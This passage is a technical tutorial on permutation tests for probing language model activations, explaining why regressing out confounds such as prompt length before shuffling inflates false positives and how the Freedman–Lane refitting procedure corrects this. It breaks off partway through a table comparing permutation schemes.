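# Removing confounds before a permutation test on model internals: when it inflates false positives and how to avoid it

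## The test, its null hypothesis and the terms it needs

An analyst uses a permutation test to check whether two measurements are associated. They compute a measure of association on the real data, shuffle one of the two measurements many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher in 1935. The test suits research on the internals of language models because it works with almost any measure of association, including the accuracy of a trained classifier, and does not require normally distributed data. Its weakness is that it does not account for confounds. If long prompts produce both a certain internal state and more refusals, the state and the refusals will be associated even if neither affects the other. A common shortcut is to remove the confounds once, by regression, and shuffle what remains, but this can give too many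 false positives, and sometimes too few.

Suppose a researcher has a language model answer N = 100 prompts, and a judge rates each answer for refusal or another behaviour, such as sycophancy. This gives one behaviour score per prompt. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. The researcher saves the vector at one layer for the last token of each prompt and stacks the 100 vectors into a table with 100 rows and P columns, one per activation dimension. P is usually in the thousands. The researcher also records each prompt's length in tokens and a set of yes/no indicators for its format. Together with the intercept, a column of ones that absorbs the average, these make R = 16 confound columns. The researcher wants to know whether the activations are related to refusal after accounting for those 16 columns.

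Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran a similar test without the confound columns. Llama-3.3-70B answered 100 prompts whose framing conflicted mildly with the values that developers usually train into models. It responded to 42 with a clarifying question and gave some other kind of answer to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali recorded 8,192 activation dimensions per prompt before the model began its answer, and trained a probe on them. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. With 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so Jalal-Kamali scored it only on prompts outside its training set. Balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, peaked at 0.866. None of 200 runs with shuffled labels scored as high, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

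### How an ordinary permutation test works

The logic is easiest to see on data small enough to list every arrangement. *Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) uses seven sessions of a laboratory asset market. In three sessions the traders had plenty of cash, and average share prices were 3.43, 3.73 and 3.97. In the other four they had plenty of shares, and average prices were 3.03, 3.32, 2.55 and 3.06. The mean for the cash-rich sessions is higher by 0.72. If the extra cash made no difference, any three of the seven prices were equally likely to be labelled "cash-rich", and there are 35 ways to pick three from seven. Only the real arrangement gives a difference of 0.72 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 1/35, about 0.029. One other arrangement is at least as extreme in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/35.

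One hundred prompts have far too many orderings to enumerate, so the researcher samples them:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data. It could be the absolute correlation between the scores and one activation dimension, or the held-out accuracy of a probe.
2. Shuffle the 100 scores among the prompts, leaving the activations in place.
3. Recompute the statistic in exactly the same way, including any tuning that went into the original.
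4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the shuffles that match or beat the real value.
5. Compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

The two ones in that formula stand for the real ordering, which is itself one of the possible orderings. Leaving them out looks harmless, since count/B is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that it isn't. When there is no real association, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so at a threshold of 5% the uncorrected version rejects with probability (⌊0.05B⌋ + 1)/(B + 1). That is 9.5% for 20 shuffles and 5.5% for 200. Things get worse with many tests. Their example is 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, which gives around 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene does anything, and no correction for multiple testing can get rid of a zero. A researcher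 who tested 8,192 activation dimensions one by one would collect about eight. (Strictly, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out, the corrected formula is exact when the shuffles are all distinct and none reproduces the real order. Drawing them with replacement makes p very slightly too large, which doesn't matter with 100 prompts.)

The corrected formula also sets a minimum p-value. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, which is Jalal-Kamali's p-value. A p-value at the minimum reflects the number of shuffles as much as the strength of the association.

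The false positive rate is the share of tests that reject the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no association, when it is true. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under every distribution the null hypothesis allows, the probability that p ≤ c is at most c for every c between 0 and 1. A valid test at the 5% level therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%. Statisticians call a test liberal when the rate can exceed the stated level, and conservative when the rate stays below it. A conservative test limits false positives but can miss real associations.

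The p-value is valid if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The real statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 statistics (itself and the B permuted ones), so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws, as long as every pair is dependent in the same way.

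Confounds violate the assumption of exchangeability. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a test for sex differences that allows for age. Even if sex has no effect, younger and older people may differ, so the data are not exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Similarly, if long prompts draw more refusals, a score from a 2,000-token prompt is not a plausible substitute for one from a 20-token prompt, and shuffling the scores produces datasets that would not arise under the null hypothesis.

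### Taking the confounds out

The usual way to bring confounds in is a linear model:

Y = Xβ + Zγ + ε

Here Y holds the 100 behaviour scores, X the activation dimension or dimensions under test, and Z the 100 × 16 table of confounds. The coefficients β and γ say how strongly each column bears on the scores, and ε is the error. (The roles of X and Y can be swapped. In brain imaging, the field Winkler and colleagues write for, the measured signal goes in Y.)

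If the researcher knew γ, the problem would be over. Subtracting Zγ from Y would leave pure error whenever β = 0, and with exchangeable errors the shuffle would be exact. But nobody knows γ, so the researcher estimates it by least squares and keeps the residuals, the part of Y that the confounds fail to predict:

e = (I − ZZ⁺)Y

Here I is the identity matrix and Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z. Multiplying Y by Z⁺ gives the least-squares coefficients, so ZZ⁺Y is the best linear prediction of the scores from the confounds. I − ZZ⁺ is the residual-forming matrix, and "residualising" a variable means multiplying it by this matrix. The researcher can residualise the activations as well as the scores.

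Residuals are generally not exchangeable, even when the errors are. Suppose the errors are independent and all have variance σ². The residuals then have covariance σ²(I − ZZ⁺), whose off-diagonal entries are generally neither zero nor equal to each other. With 16 confound columns, the 100 residuals satisfy 16 linear constraints, so only 84 can vary freely.

### Three null hypotheses

"The activations have nothing to do with refusal" can refer to at least three different null hypotheses, and a p-value for one does not apply to the others.

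- No association at all: the scores are independent of the activations, confounds or no confounds.
- No linear association given the confounds: β = 0 in the model above.
- Conditional independence: among prompts with identical confound values, the activations carry no information about the score. In symbols, p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z).

For one activation dimension and one score, β = 0 means that the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, is zero. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, note that this is equivalent to conditional independence when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise, either condition can hold without the other. If refusals become more common as an activation moves away from its average in either direction, β can be zero even though the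 activation is informative about refusal. If the activation and the refusal score both follow a curve in prompt length, a linear length column removes only the linear part of each, and the remaining curved parts are correlated. The researcher then finds a linear association "given length" between two variables whose relationship is fully explained by length.

Shah and Peters give a more difficult example, in which the confound Z affects only the spread of the two variables, so that each is noise multiplied by Z. The variables are conditionally independent given Z and their residuals are uncorrelated, but the residuals tend to be large on the same observations. Any test sensitive to that kind of dependence will wrongly reject the null hypothesis of conditional independence.

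No test can check conditional independence directly for a continuous confound without further assumptions. Shah and Peters proved that if a test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%, however strong that dependence is. Plain independence can be tested without such assumptions, because a permutation test always controls the false positive rate. So can conditional independence when the confound has only a couple of values, such as prompt format, because the researcher can test within each value and combine the results. For a confound like length, the researcher has to assume a form for the confound's effect, which the model above takes to be linear.

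### What shuffling the raw labels shows

Shuffling the raw behaviour scores tests only the first hypothesis, that there is no association at all. The shuffle breaks the link between refusal and activations, but also between refusal and everything else about the prompt, including length and format. The real probe's score is then compared with scores from datasets in which nothing predicts refusal, so a probe that picks up only length will easily score higher.

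*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) probes a model's activations for the difference between sound statistical methodology and misapplied jargon. The jargon prompts were shorter in all three subject areas (379 tokens against 384, 418 against 444, and 438 against 479). A predictor that used only length reached an AUC of 0.81, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random case of one class above a random case of the other, and 0.5 is guessing. None of 1,000 label shuffles matched that AUC, so the raw-label test finds prompt length highly significant as a predictor of misapplied jargon. Pradhan and Goley intended this as a baseline, and then projected the length direction out of the activations. The probe's AUC on unseen subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which is still above chance, so the probe had been using more than length.

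Other work draws a stronger conclusion from the same test. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers. AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones, and the paper concludes that the probe tracks correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". This doesn't follow, because if the probe had detected only text length, shuffling would have broken the link between length and the labels too, and AUC would have fallen just as far. The shuffle does rule out a pipeline that produces high accuracy even from meaningless labels, which is well worth checking with thousands of dimensions.

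As a more relevant control, Jalal-Kamali ran the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had never produced the answers in question. The probe reached 0.72, so its margin over chance was roughly three-fifths of the large model's. The small model could only be representing the prompts, and the probe apparently worked because the prompts that drew clarifying questions were already more ambiguous.

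### Confounds, mediators and colliders

All of this assumes that the 16 columns belong in Z, and not everything correlated with both sides does.

Prompt length was a confound in *Rift* (2026), which compared a rank measure of a model's internal states on honest and lying prompts. The lying prompts were longer because they carried role-play instructions, and the measure depends on sequence length. Padding the honest prompts with filler to equal length raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts. This removed about a quarter of the original gap, and the lying prompt still scored higher in all 20 pairs. Collecting more prompts would not have fixed the original comparison, because the difference in length distorts the results consistently rather than adding noise. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) makes this argument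 for measures that share a length bias.

It's also easy to blame the wrong variable. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) pooled data from four styles of prompt and found a correlation of −0.758 between response length and a score computed from selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Within the four styles, the correlations were −0.68, +0.22, −0.28 and −0.03. Prompt style alone explained 64% of the variance in the score, and length alone explained 43%. A researcher who removed length but left out the indicators for prompt style would have removed the wrong variable.

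A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect, so removing it removes some of the effect. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model towards a terser style and found that it gave required financial-risk warnings about 22 percentage points less often. Adjusting for the logarithm of response length flipped the sign, as if the training had encouraged warnings. Han discarded that regression because the training had shortened the responses, and instead instructed the original and trained models to write to set lengths. The gap was then 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters and undetectable at 100 and 200, so brevity carried most of the effect. Similarly, if an activation pattern makes a model terse and thereby makes it drop warnings, residualising on response length would hide a real influence.

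A collider is a common effect of the two variables being tested. Response length can also be one. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicted the length of the coming answer from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt, with an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 50.5 from surface features of the prompt and 58.7 from a constant guess. This is consistent with the internal state helping to set the length, but doesn't prove it. Refusing also tends to shorten an answer. If an activation direction makes the model wordy but has nothing to do with refusal, holding length fixed creates an association between wordiness and refusal. Among answers of exactly 60 tokens, the refusals come mostly from wordy states because refusals are usually shorter than that, while the full answers come mostly from terse states because full answers are usually longer. The distortion can be large. In a worked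 example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), adjusting for a collider changes a true coefficient of 0.20 to −0.19. Keeping only answers of similar length doesn't avoid the problem, since *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) counts subsetting as a source of the same bias.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that neither a mediator nor a collider is a confounder. No permutation scheme will detect the mistake of adjusting for one as if it were, because the association created by adjusting for a collider is really there in the adjusted data. Considering timing helps avoid this mistake. The prompt exists before the model runs, so its length cannot be an effect of the activations or of the refusal, whereas response length can be an effect of both. The length column in the 100-prompt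 example is therefore prompt length. Timing is not a guarantee, though. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting even for variables fixed before the treatment can introduce bias.

Even with the right columns in Z, residualising both the activations and the scores once, before shuffling, pushes the false positive rate above its nominal level. Residualising only one of them leaves the rate about right or too low. The excess grows with R relative to N. For a single activation dimension, 16 columns and 100 prompts turn a nominal 5% into roughly 7%, but with 10,000 prompts the excess is too small to notice. The excess can be much larger when the statistic fits a weighted combination of many dimensions to the same prompts. Refitting the confounds after every shuffle removes most of it, at least in the simple cases.

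## Why shuffling residuals gives too many false positives

Suppose a researcher has only four prompts, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 (in hundreds of tokens), and regresses their behaviour scores on an intercept and length. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the covariance of the residuals, σ²(I − ZZ⁺), works out as follows, in units of σ²:

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
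| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The variances on the diagonal are 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. They are smaller at the ends because a fitted line follows the end points more closely than the middle ones. The residual from the shortest prompt is typically about two-thirds the size of the residual from the next shortest, so the two are not interchangeable.

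Unequal variances are only part of the problem. Suppose the confound is prompt format instead, with two prompts in each of two formats. Every residual then has the same variance, 0.5, but the residuals within each format sum to zero, so the four are always a, −a, b, −b. Swapping the second and third gives a, b, −a, −b, and the two formats now generally have different averages. The shuffle has put back some of the difference between formats that the regression removed.

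The same thing happens with length. The residuals 1, −1, −1, 1 have zero correlation with the lengths 1 to 4, as least-squares residuals always do. Swapping the first two gives −1, 1, −1, 1, whose correlation with length is 0.45. PRIMER-e's *Conditional tests*, a page from a manual for permutation software, describes the residuals as exchangeable because they are independent of the confound, then adds that they stop being independent of it once permuted. But if shuffling changes how the residuals relate to the confound, they were not exchangeable.

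The real ordering therefore differs from the shuffled ones even when the activations don't matter, because it is the only one in which both sides are guaranteed to be free of the confounds. Its statistic is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) lists permutation after fitting among the procedures for which the usual proof of exactness can break down. That alone doesn't establish how far the false positive rate moves, or in which direction.

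### One activation dimension

For a single activation dimension and a single behaviour score, the error is simple enough to derive. Call the two sets of residuals e_x and e_y. Both average zero, because the confounds include an intercept, so their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (e_x · e_y) / (|e_x| |e_y|)

1. In the real order, both vectors lie in the space of N − R dimensions that the confounds leave free. If the errors are Gaussian and the null hypothesis is true, e_y points in a random direction within that space. The squared cosines between e_y and any N − R perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/(N − R). So r has variance 1/(N − R).
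2. After a shuffle, e_y still averages zero but satisfies none of the other constraints. It can point anywhere in a space of N − 1 dimensions. The variance of r over all shuffles is exactly 1/(N − 1), whatever the numbers in e_x and e_y.
3. The researcher takes the cutoff from the shuffles, at about ±1.96/√(N − 1) for a two-sided 5% test. The real correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − R), which is larger, so it passes the cutoff too often.

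With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the false positive rate is approximately

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 × √((N − R)/(N − 1)))]

The false positive rate is about 7% with 100 prompts and 16 confound columns, about 16% with 100 prompts and 50 columns, and about 5.2% with 1,000 prompts and 16 columns. These rates are approximations from the derivation, not simulation results. For the four prompts above, the variance is 1/2 in the real order and 1/3 after shuffling.

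A nominal 5% test that rejects 7% of the time has a proportionally larger excess at stricter thresholds, which matter when testing thousands of dimensions. With 100 prompts and 16 columns, a nominal 0.1% test rejects about 0.25% of the time. At the Bonferroni threshold for 8,192 dimensions (5% divided by 8,192), the true rate is around five times the nominal one.

The correlations vary less after shuffling because the shuffled residuals are no longer free of the confounds. In the real order, the confounds explain none of the variance in e_y. After shuffling, they explain (R − 1)/(N − 1) of it on average by chance, or 15% in the running example. That part of e_y adds nothing to its correlation with e_x, because e_x is uncorrelated with the confounds. The total variance of e_y stays the same, so the correlation tends to be closer to zero.

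### Kennedy's method

Statisticians call this procedure Kennedy's method, after a 1995 paper by the econometrician Peter Kennedy. He proposed residualising both variables, shuffling one set of residuals, and taking the simple correlation or slope between them. He believed this would give the same results as an earlier test by Freedman and Lane with much less computing, because their test refits the confounds after every shuffle.

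Anderson and Robinson (2001), in *Permutation Tests for Linear Models*, found where the equivalence fails. The two methods do give the same slope after any given shuffle. Because e_x is free of the confounds, it makes no difference to the slope whether the confounds' chance contribution to the shuffled scores is still there. But the correlation also depends on the total size of the shuffled scores, and there it does make a difference. For a single confound, the squared correlations from the two methods are related by

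r²(refitted) = r²(Kennedy) / (1 − A²)

where A is the correlation between the shuffled residuals and the confound. Since A² is never negative, Kennedy's value is never larger than the refitted one. The shuffled statistics come out too small, the real one looks more extreme than it is, and the p-value is too low. With more confounds, A² becomes the share of variance that they explain jointly, whose average is the (R − 1)/(N − 1) above. So the algebra and the counting of dimensions describe the same error.

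Anderson and Robinson point out that a researcher who refits the confounds but compares raw slopes, instead of correlations or t-statistics, is still running Kennedy's test.

They also simulated the size of the error, with 10,000 datasets per setting, 999 shuffles per dataset and normally distributed errors. The table gives the percentage of true null hypotheses that Kennedy's method rejected at a nominal 5%. In brackets is the rate that follows from comparing N − R with N − 1 dimensions. (At these sample sizes the normal approximation is poor, so the bracketed figures use the exact distribution of a correlation between random directions.)

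| Observations | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.9 (6.4) | 13.1 (13.5) | 61.0 (60.9) |
| 20 | 5.7 (5.7) | 8.6 (8.5) | 16.7 (17.1) |
| 40 | 5.2 (5.3) | 6.0 (6.3) | 9.0 (8.7) |

The simulated and derived false positive rates agree to within half a percentage point in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, with 12 observations, one confound and an intercept, the simulated rate is 1.5 points higher than the derived rate, more than simulation noise would explain. A researcher with a single activation dimension can still predict the inflation fairly well from N and R alone. Inflation is worst with 12 observations and 10 confound columns, which leave two free dimensions, because two random directions in a plane are often close to parallel.

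Anderson and Robinson also found too many false positives with very skewed errors, so assuming normality doesn't explain the inflation. They expected the same problem in tests on matrices of distances between observations. Smouse and colleagues had proposed a shortcut for those tests in 1986 that is equivalent to Kennedy's from 1995.

The error is easy to overlook when there are few confounds. In their 2014 comparison of permutation methods, Winkler and colleagues ran 768 scenarios in which the null hypothesis was true. Each had one confound, an intercept, and between 12 and 96 observations. Kennedy's method rejected the null significantly too often in 21% of the scenarios, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance, and significantly too rarely in 1%. But most of the individual false positive rates they print are between 5% and 7%, and at 96 observations the rates for Kennedy's method are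 5.2% or 5.3%.

This may be why some of the literature is reassuring. Hardin, Quesada and colleagues (2025), in *The Exchangeability Assumption for Permutation Tests of Multiple Regression Models*, tell statistics teachers that the choice of what to permute hardly affects false positives in ordinary regression, as long as the observations are independent. They mention Kennedy's method but don't include it in their comparison. The four methods they compare all refit the whole regression after each shuffle and use a t-statistic, and their example has a single confound. Their conclusion is sound for those methods, but it doesn't extend to shuffling residuals without refitting, especially with 16 confound columns.

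### Removing the confounds from one side only

A researcher might residualise only the behaviour scores and correlate them with the raw activations. This happens easily when someone else has already adjusted the scores for length. The approach is known in the regression literature as the Still–White method, and it usually produces too few false positives rather than too many.

Split the raw activation dimension, with its average subtracted, into the part the confounds explain and the residual e_x. The explained part is perpendicular to the residualised scores, so it adds nothing to the numerator of the correlation, but it does add to the denominator. If the confounds explain a share s of the activation dimension's variance, the observed correlation is the partial correlation multiplied by √(1 − s), and its variance is

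(1 − s)/(N − R)

The shuffled correlation still has variance 1/(N − 1). Suppose the confounds explain 40% of the activation dimension. With 100 prompts and 16 columns, a nominal 5% test then rejects about 2% of the time. At 70% explained, it rejects about 0.1% of the time. (These are again derived approximations. The formula works equally well with the sides reversed, in which case s is the share of the scores that the confounds explain.)

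The two errors cancel when s equals (R − 1)/(N − 1), about 15% here, which is also the share of the activations that 15 irrelevant columns would explain by chance. So if the confounds are unrelated to the activations, removing them from the scores alone gives a test with about the right false positive rate. If they explain more than chance would, as real confounds should, the test is conservative. Its false positive rate exceeds 5% only when the confounds explain less of the activations than irrelevant columns typically would. In the extreme case, the design makes the confounds exactly uncorrelated with the activations, so s = 0 and the test behaves just like Kennedy's.

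The 2014 simulations by Winkler and colleagues provide a check on this. In the scenarios for which they report rates, the one-sided and two-sided methods have identical false positive rates whenever the tested variable is uncorrelated with the confound, either by construction or because a preliminary step removed the correlation. When the correlation is 0.8 and no such step is taken, the rates differ. In one scenario with 12 observations, the one-sided method rejected 3.6% of the time and the two-sided method 5.8%. The rates were 1.8% and 5.4% in another scenario with 24 observations, and 0.3% and 5.0% in a third with 48.

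The one-sided error is in the derived direction, but its size doesn't always match the formula. At a correlation of 0.8, the confound explains 64% of the variance. The formula then gives a rate below 1% in all three cases, but the actual rate is that low only in the third.

The factor √(1 − s) shrinks real partial correlations as well as chance ones, so this conservative test is most likely to miss a real association with refusal in the dimensions most closely tied to length. In a scan of thousands of dimensions, each has its own s, so two dimensions with the same partial correlation can get quite different p-values. Ranking dimensions by p-value would then partly rank them by how weakly they are related to length.

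### Many dimensions fitted to the same prompts

So far the statistic has been a single correlation. Researchers who study activations more often fit a weighted combination of many dimensions. If they measure the fit on the same prompts they used for fitting, two-sided removal inflates the false positive rate much more.

Suppose we regress one residualised behaviour score on P residualised activation dimensions and use the share of variance explained as the statistic. If there is no association, the regression still explains P/(N − R) of the variance on average in the real order, because the P dimensions take up that fraction of the space the scores can occupy. After a shuffle, the average is P/(N − 1).

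With 100 prompts and 16 confound columns, the averages for P = 16 are 19.0% in the real order and 16.2% after shuffling. For P = 60, they are 71.4% and 60.6%. The gap between the real and shuffled averages grows in proportion to P, while the spread of the shuffled values grows much more slowly. The gap is therefore about half a standard deviation of the shuffled values at P = 16 and more than one and a half at P = 60.

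To turn this into a false positive rate, compare two F distributions, the standard distributions for a regression's explained variance relative to what is left over. With Gaussian errors, the real statistic corresponds to an F distribution with P and N − R − P degrees of freedom. The shuffled statistic corresponds approximately to one with P and N − 1 − P. The researcher's cutoff is the top 5% of the shuffled distribution:

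- At P = 16, the cutoff is about 25% of variance explained, and unrelated activations exceed it about 15% of the time.
- At P = 60, the cutoff is about 72%, hardly above what unrelated activations explain on average in the real order. They exceed it about 50% of the time.

Both rates are derived approximations. They use the same number of prompts and the same list of confounds as the 7% case, and only the number of fitted dimensions differs. Adding prompts lowers the rate a great deal, to about 6% for P = 60 at N = 1,000. With the original number of prompts, once P reaches N − R = 84, the regression fits the real residuals perfectly whatever the activations contain, and that case needs separate treatment.

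### Canonical correlation analysis

The largest published error rates come from canonical correlation analysis, which fits weights to the columns of two tables with the same rows. For example, each row could be a prompt, with 20 behaviour ratings in one table and 16 summary measures of the activations in the other. The method finds a weighted combination of columns from each table such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The method then finds a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller table has columns. Two tables of pure noise can produce a high first correlation, so the analysis needs a significance test.

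Brain-imaging researchers use the method to relate scans to questionnaires and test scores. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) lists more than a dozen such studies. Most regressed out confounds first, and all used some form of permutation test. To test this combination, Winkler and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets of random normal numbers, each with 100 rows, 16 variables on one side and 20 on the other. For each dataset, they added 15 random confounds and an intercept, regressed these out of both sides, and shuffled the residuals 2,000 times. Their statistic was Wilks' lambda, which combines all the canonical correlations into one number.

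The test found a significant association in 83.85% of the datasets (95% confidence interval 82.2% to 85.4%), although none contained one. The second canonical correlation was also significant in 44% of datasets, where a researcher following the usual procedure would have reported more than one independent pattern, and the third was significant in 13%. In a valid stepwise test, which examines each correlation only if the previous one is significant, these rates would be 0.25% for the second and about 0.01% for the third.

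Counting dimensions also explains this figure. Suppose the statistic is the sum of the squared canonical correlations, which is closely related to Wilks' lambda. For unrelated tables with 16 and 20 columns, this sum averages 16 × 20/(N − 1) = 3.23 after a shuffle and 16 × 20/(N − R) = 3.81 in the real order. The shuffled sums have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the 5% cutoff is near 3.57. Because this is below the real-order average, the test should reject about 84% of the time by this approximation.

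Winkler and colleagues then ran the same test but removed 15 confounds from one table and a separate, independently generated set of 15 from the other. The false positive rate fell to 5.55%, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 6.6%, which includes the nominal 5%. Each table lost as many dimensions as before, so the error comes from removing the same confounds from both tables, not from losing dimensions. Removing the same confounds confines both sets of residuals to the same 84 dimensions, which brings them closer together than chance would, and a shuffle moves one set out of that shared space. Residuals from two unrelated sets of confounds are not confined to a shared space, except that both average zero, so a shuffle changes little.

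In practice, this rarely helps, because a researcher who wants to account for length usually removes it from both the activations and the scores. When the two lists of confounds only partly overlap, Winkler and colleagues expect an error rate between those for no overlap and complete overlap, though they did not simulate that case. They found that two ways of transforming the residuals into fewer rows before shuffling brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, even with shared confounds.

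They describe the inflation as "not a complete surprise", because the procedure is Kennedy's, applied to two tables, and Anderson and Robinson had already warned about it. But Anderson and Robinson had only 12 observations and 10 confound columns when they found a false positive rate of 61%. In canonical correlation analysis, the rate exceeded 80% with 100 observations and 16 confound columns, and few researchers would worry about 16 columns at that sample size.

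A further simulation varied the sample size, with 20 confounds plus an intercept and 1,000 datasets per setting. In half of the runs, Winkler and colleagues also reduced each table to 10 columns before the analysis, using principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of combinations that keep as much of the variance as possible. These are the false positive rates at a nominal 5%:

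| Observations | 16 and 20 columns | 10 and 10 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.6% | 59.2% |
| 200 | 42.2% | 22.3% |
| 400 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 600 | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 5.0% |

Reducing the columns lowers the false positive rate, as expected if the number of fitted dimensions causes the problem, but a test with a 59% false positive rate is still useless. Without that reduction, the rate is still measurably too high with 1,000 observations, at 7.7% with a confidence interval that starts at 6.2%.

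A rule of thumb based only on the ratio of confounds to prompts would miss most of this inflation, because the false positive rate also depends on how many variables are tested. With the same 21 columns and 100 observations, the derived rate is about 8% for a single activation dimension and a single score, while Winkler and colleagues found a rate of 96.6% for tables of 16 and 20 columns.

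## Refitting the confounds after every shuffle: the Freedman–Lane test

Residualise-then-shuffle goes wrong because the real statistic comes from scores that are free of the confounds, while the shuffled statistics do not. Freedman and Lane had published a test without this flaw in 1983, twelve years before Kennedy proposed his shortcut. They keep the confounds in the model and fit them again after every shuffle. For behaviour scores Y, an activation dimension X and confounds Z, the steps are:

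1. Regress Y on X and Z together, and record the t-statistic for X. (For several activation dimensions at once, record the F-statistic.)
2. Regress Y on Z alone, and keep the fitted values and the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the unshuffled fitted values. This gives a set of artificial scores.
5. Regress the artificial scores on X and Z together, and record the same statistic as in step 1.
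6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times, count the shuffles that match or beat the real statistic (in absolute value, for a two-sided t-test), and compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

The artificial scores depend on length and format just as the fitted scores do, but the rest of their variation is shuffled at random. Hemerik's intuition is that if the activations don't matter, the artificial scores have roughly the same distribution as the real ones, and the same holds for statistics computed from them.

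### What the refit does

Step 4 turns out to be unnecessary. Write M for the residual-forming matrix I − ZZ⁺ and Π for the matrix that reorders the rows. The artificial scores are then

Y* = ΠMY + ZZ⁺Y

By a standard result, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing Y* on X and Z gives X the same coefficient as regressing MY* on MX, and leaves the same errors. The t-statistic therefore depends on the artificial scores only through MY*. Multiplying by M removes everything linear in the confounds, including all of ZZ⁺Y, so

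MY* = MΠMY

Brainder's *Simplifying Freedman-Lane* gives this proof for a shortcut that Winkler and colleagues stated without proof in 2014. A researcher can shuffle the residuals, residualise them again, and correlate the result with the residualised activations. This gives the same p-value as the t-statistic because both statistics put the shuffles in the same order.

Kennedy's method uses ΠMY, and Freedman–Lane differs only by multiplying this by M again. In the earlier example with four prompts, a shuffle turned the residuals 1, −1, −1, 1 into −1, 1, −1, 1, which rise by 0.4 for every 100 tokens of length. The second fit removes that slope and leaves −0.4, 1.2, −1.2, 0.4. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 3.2, but the dot product with any residualised activation dimension stays the same, so the correlation grows by a factor of √(4/3.2), or about 1.12.

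On average, the second fit removes a share (R − 1)/(N − 1) of the sum of squares. This raises the variance of the shuffled correlations from 1/(N − 1) to about 1/(N − R), which is the variance in the real order. With 100 prompts and 16 confound columns, the variance rises from 1/99 to about 1/84. The correction also works for a regression on 60 activation dimensions, where it raises the share of variance explained by chance after a shuffle from 60.6% to about 71.4%.

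The Freedman–Lane test includes the confounds in the model that produces each shuffled statistic. Residualise-then-shuffle does not, so it is a different test even if a paper cites Freedman and Lane for it. The two are easy to confuse because both shuffle the residuals of a confounds-only model. Readers can tell them apart by checking the methods section for the model that produced the shuffled statistics. If the researchers regressed out length, shuffled the residuals and recomputed a plain correlation, they ran Kennedy's method or the one-sided Still–White method.

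Hemerik, Thoresen and Finos (2020) explain in *Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* that the test statistic should also be pivotal, meaning that its large-sample distribution under the null hypothesis doesn't depend on unknown quantities such as the error variance. The t-statistic has this property. Using the raw slope, which lacks it, brings back Kennedy's inflation even if the researcher refits the confounds.

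### How it compares with an exact test and with other schemes

The test would be exact if the researcher knew the true confound coefficients γ and could shuffle the true errors. Freedman–Lane uses estimates of both. Anderson and Robinson showed that this hardly matters in large samples, because the correlation between the two tests' statistics across shuffles tends to 1. In a simulated dataset with 40 observations, the correlation was 0.999.

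Statisticians have proposed shuffling several other quantities. All the schemes in this table refit the full model after every shuffle, so none of them inflates false positives the way Kennedy's method does.

| Scheme | What it shuffles | What it refits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman–Lane | Residuals of the scores after fitting the confounds | Activations and confounds | Unequal error variance; a very strong real effect can leak into the shuffled data and cost power |
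| Smith | Residualised activations | Activations and confounds | Unequal error variance |
| Draper–Stoneman | Raw activations | Activations and confounds | Breaks the link between activations and confounds; erratic in small samples with skewed errors if the researcher flips signs instead of shuffling |
| Manly | Raw scores | Activations and confounds | An extreme outlier in a confound |
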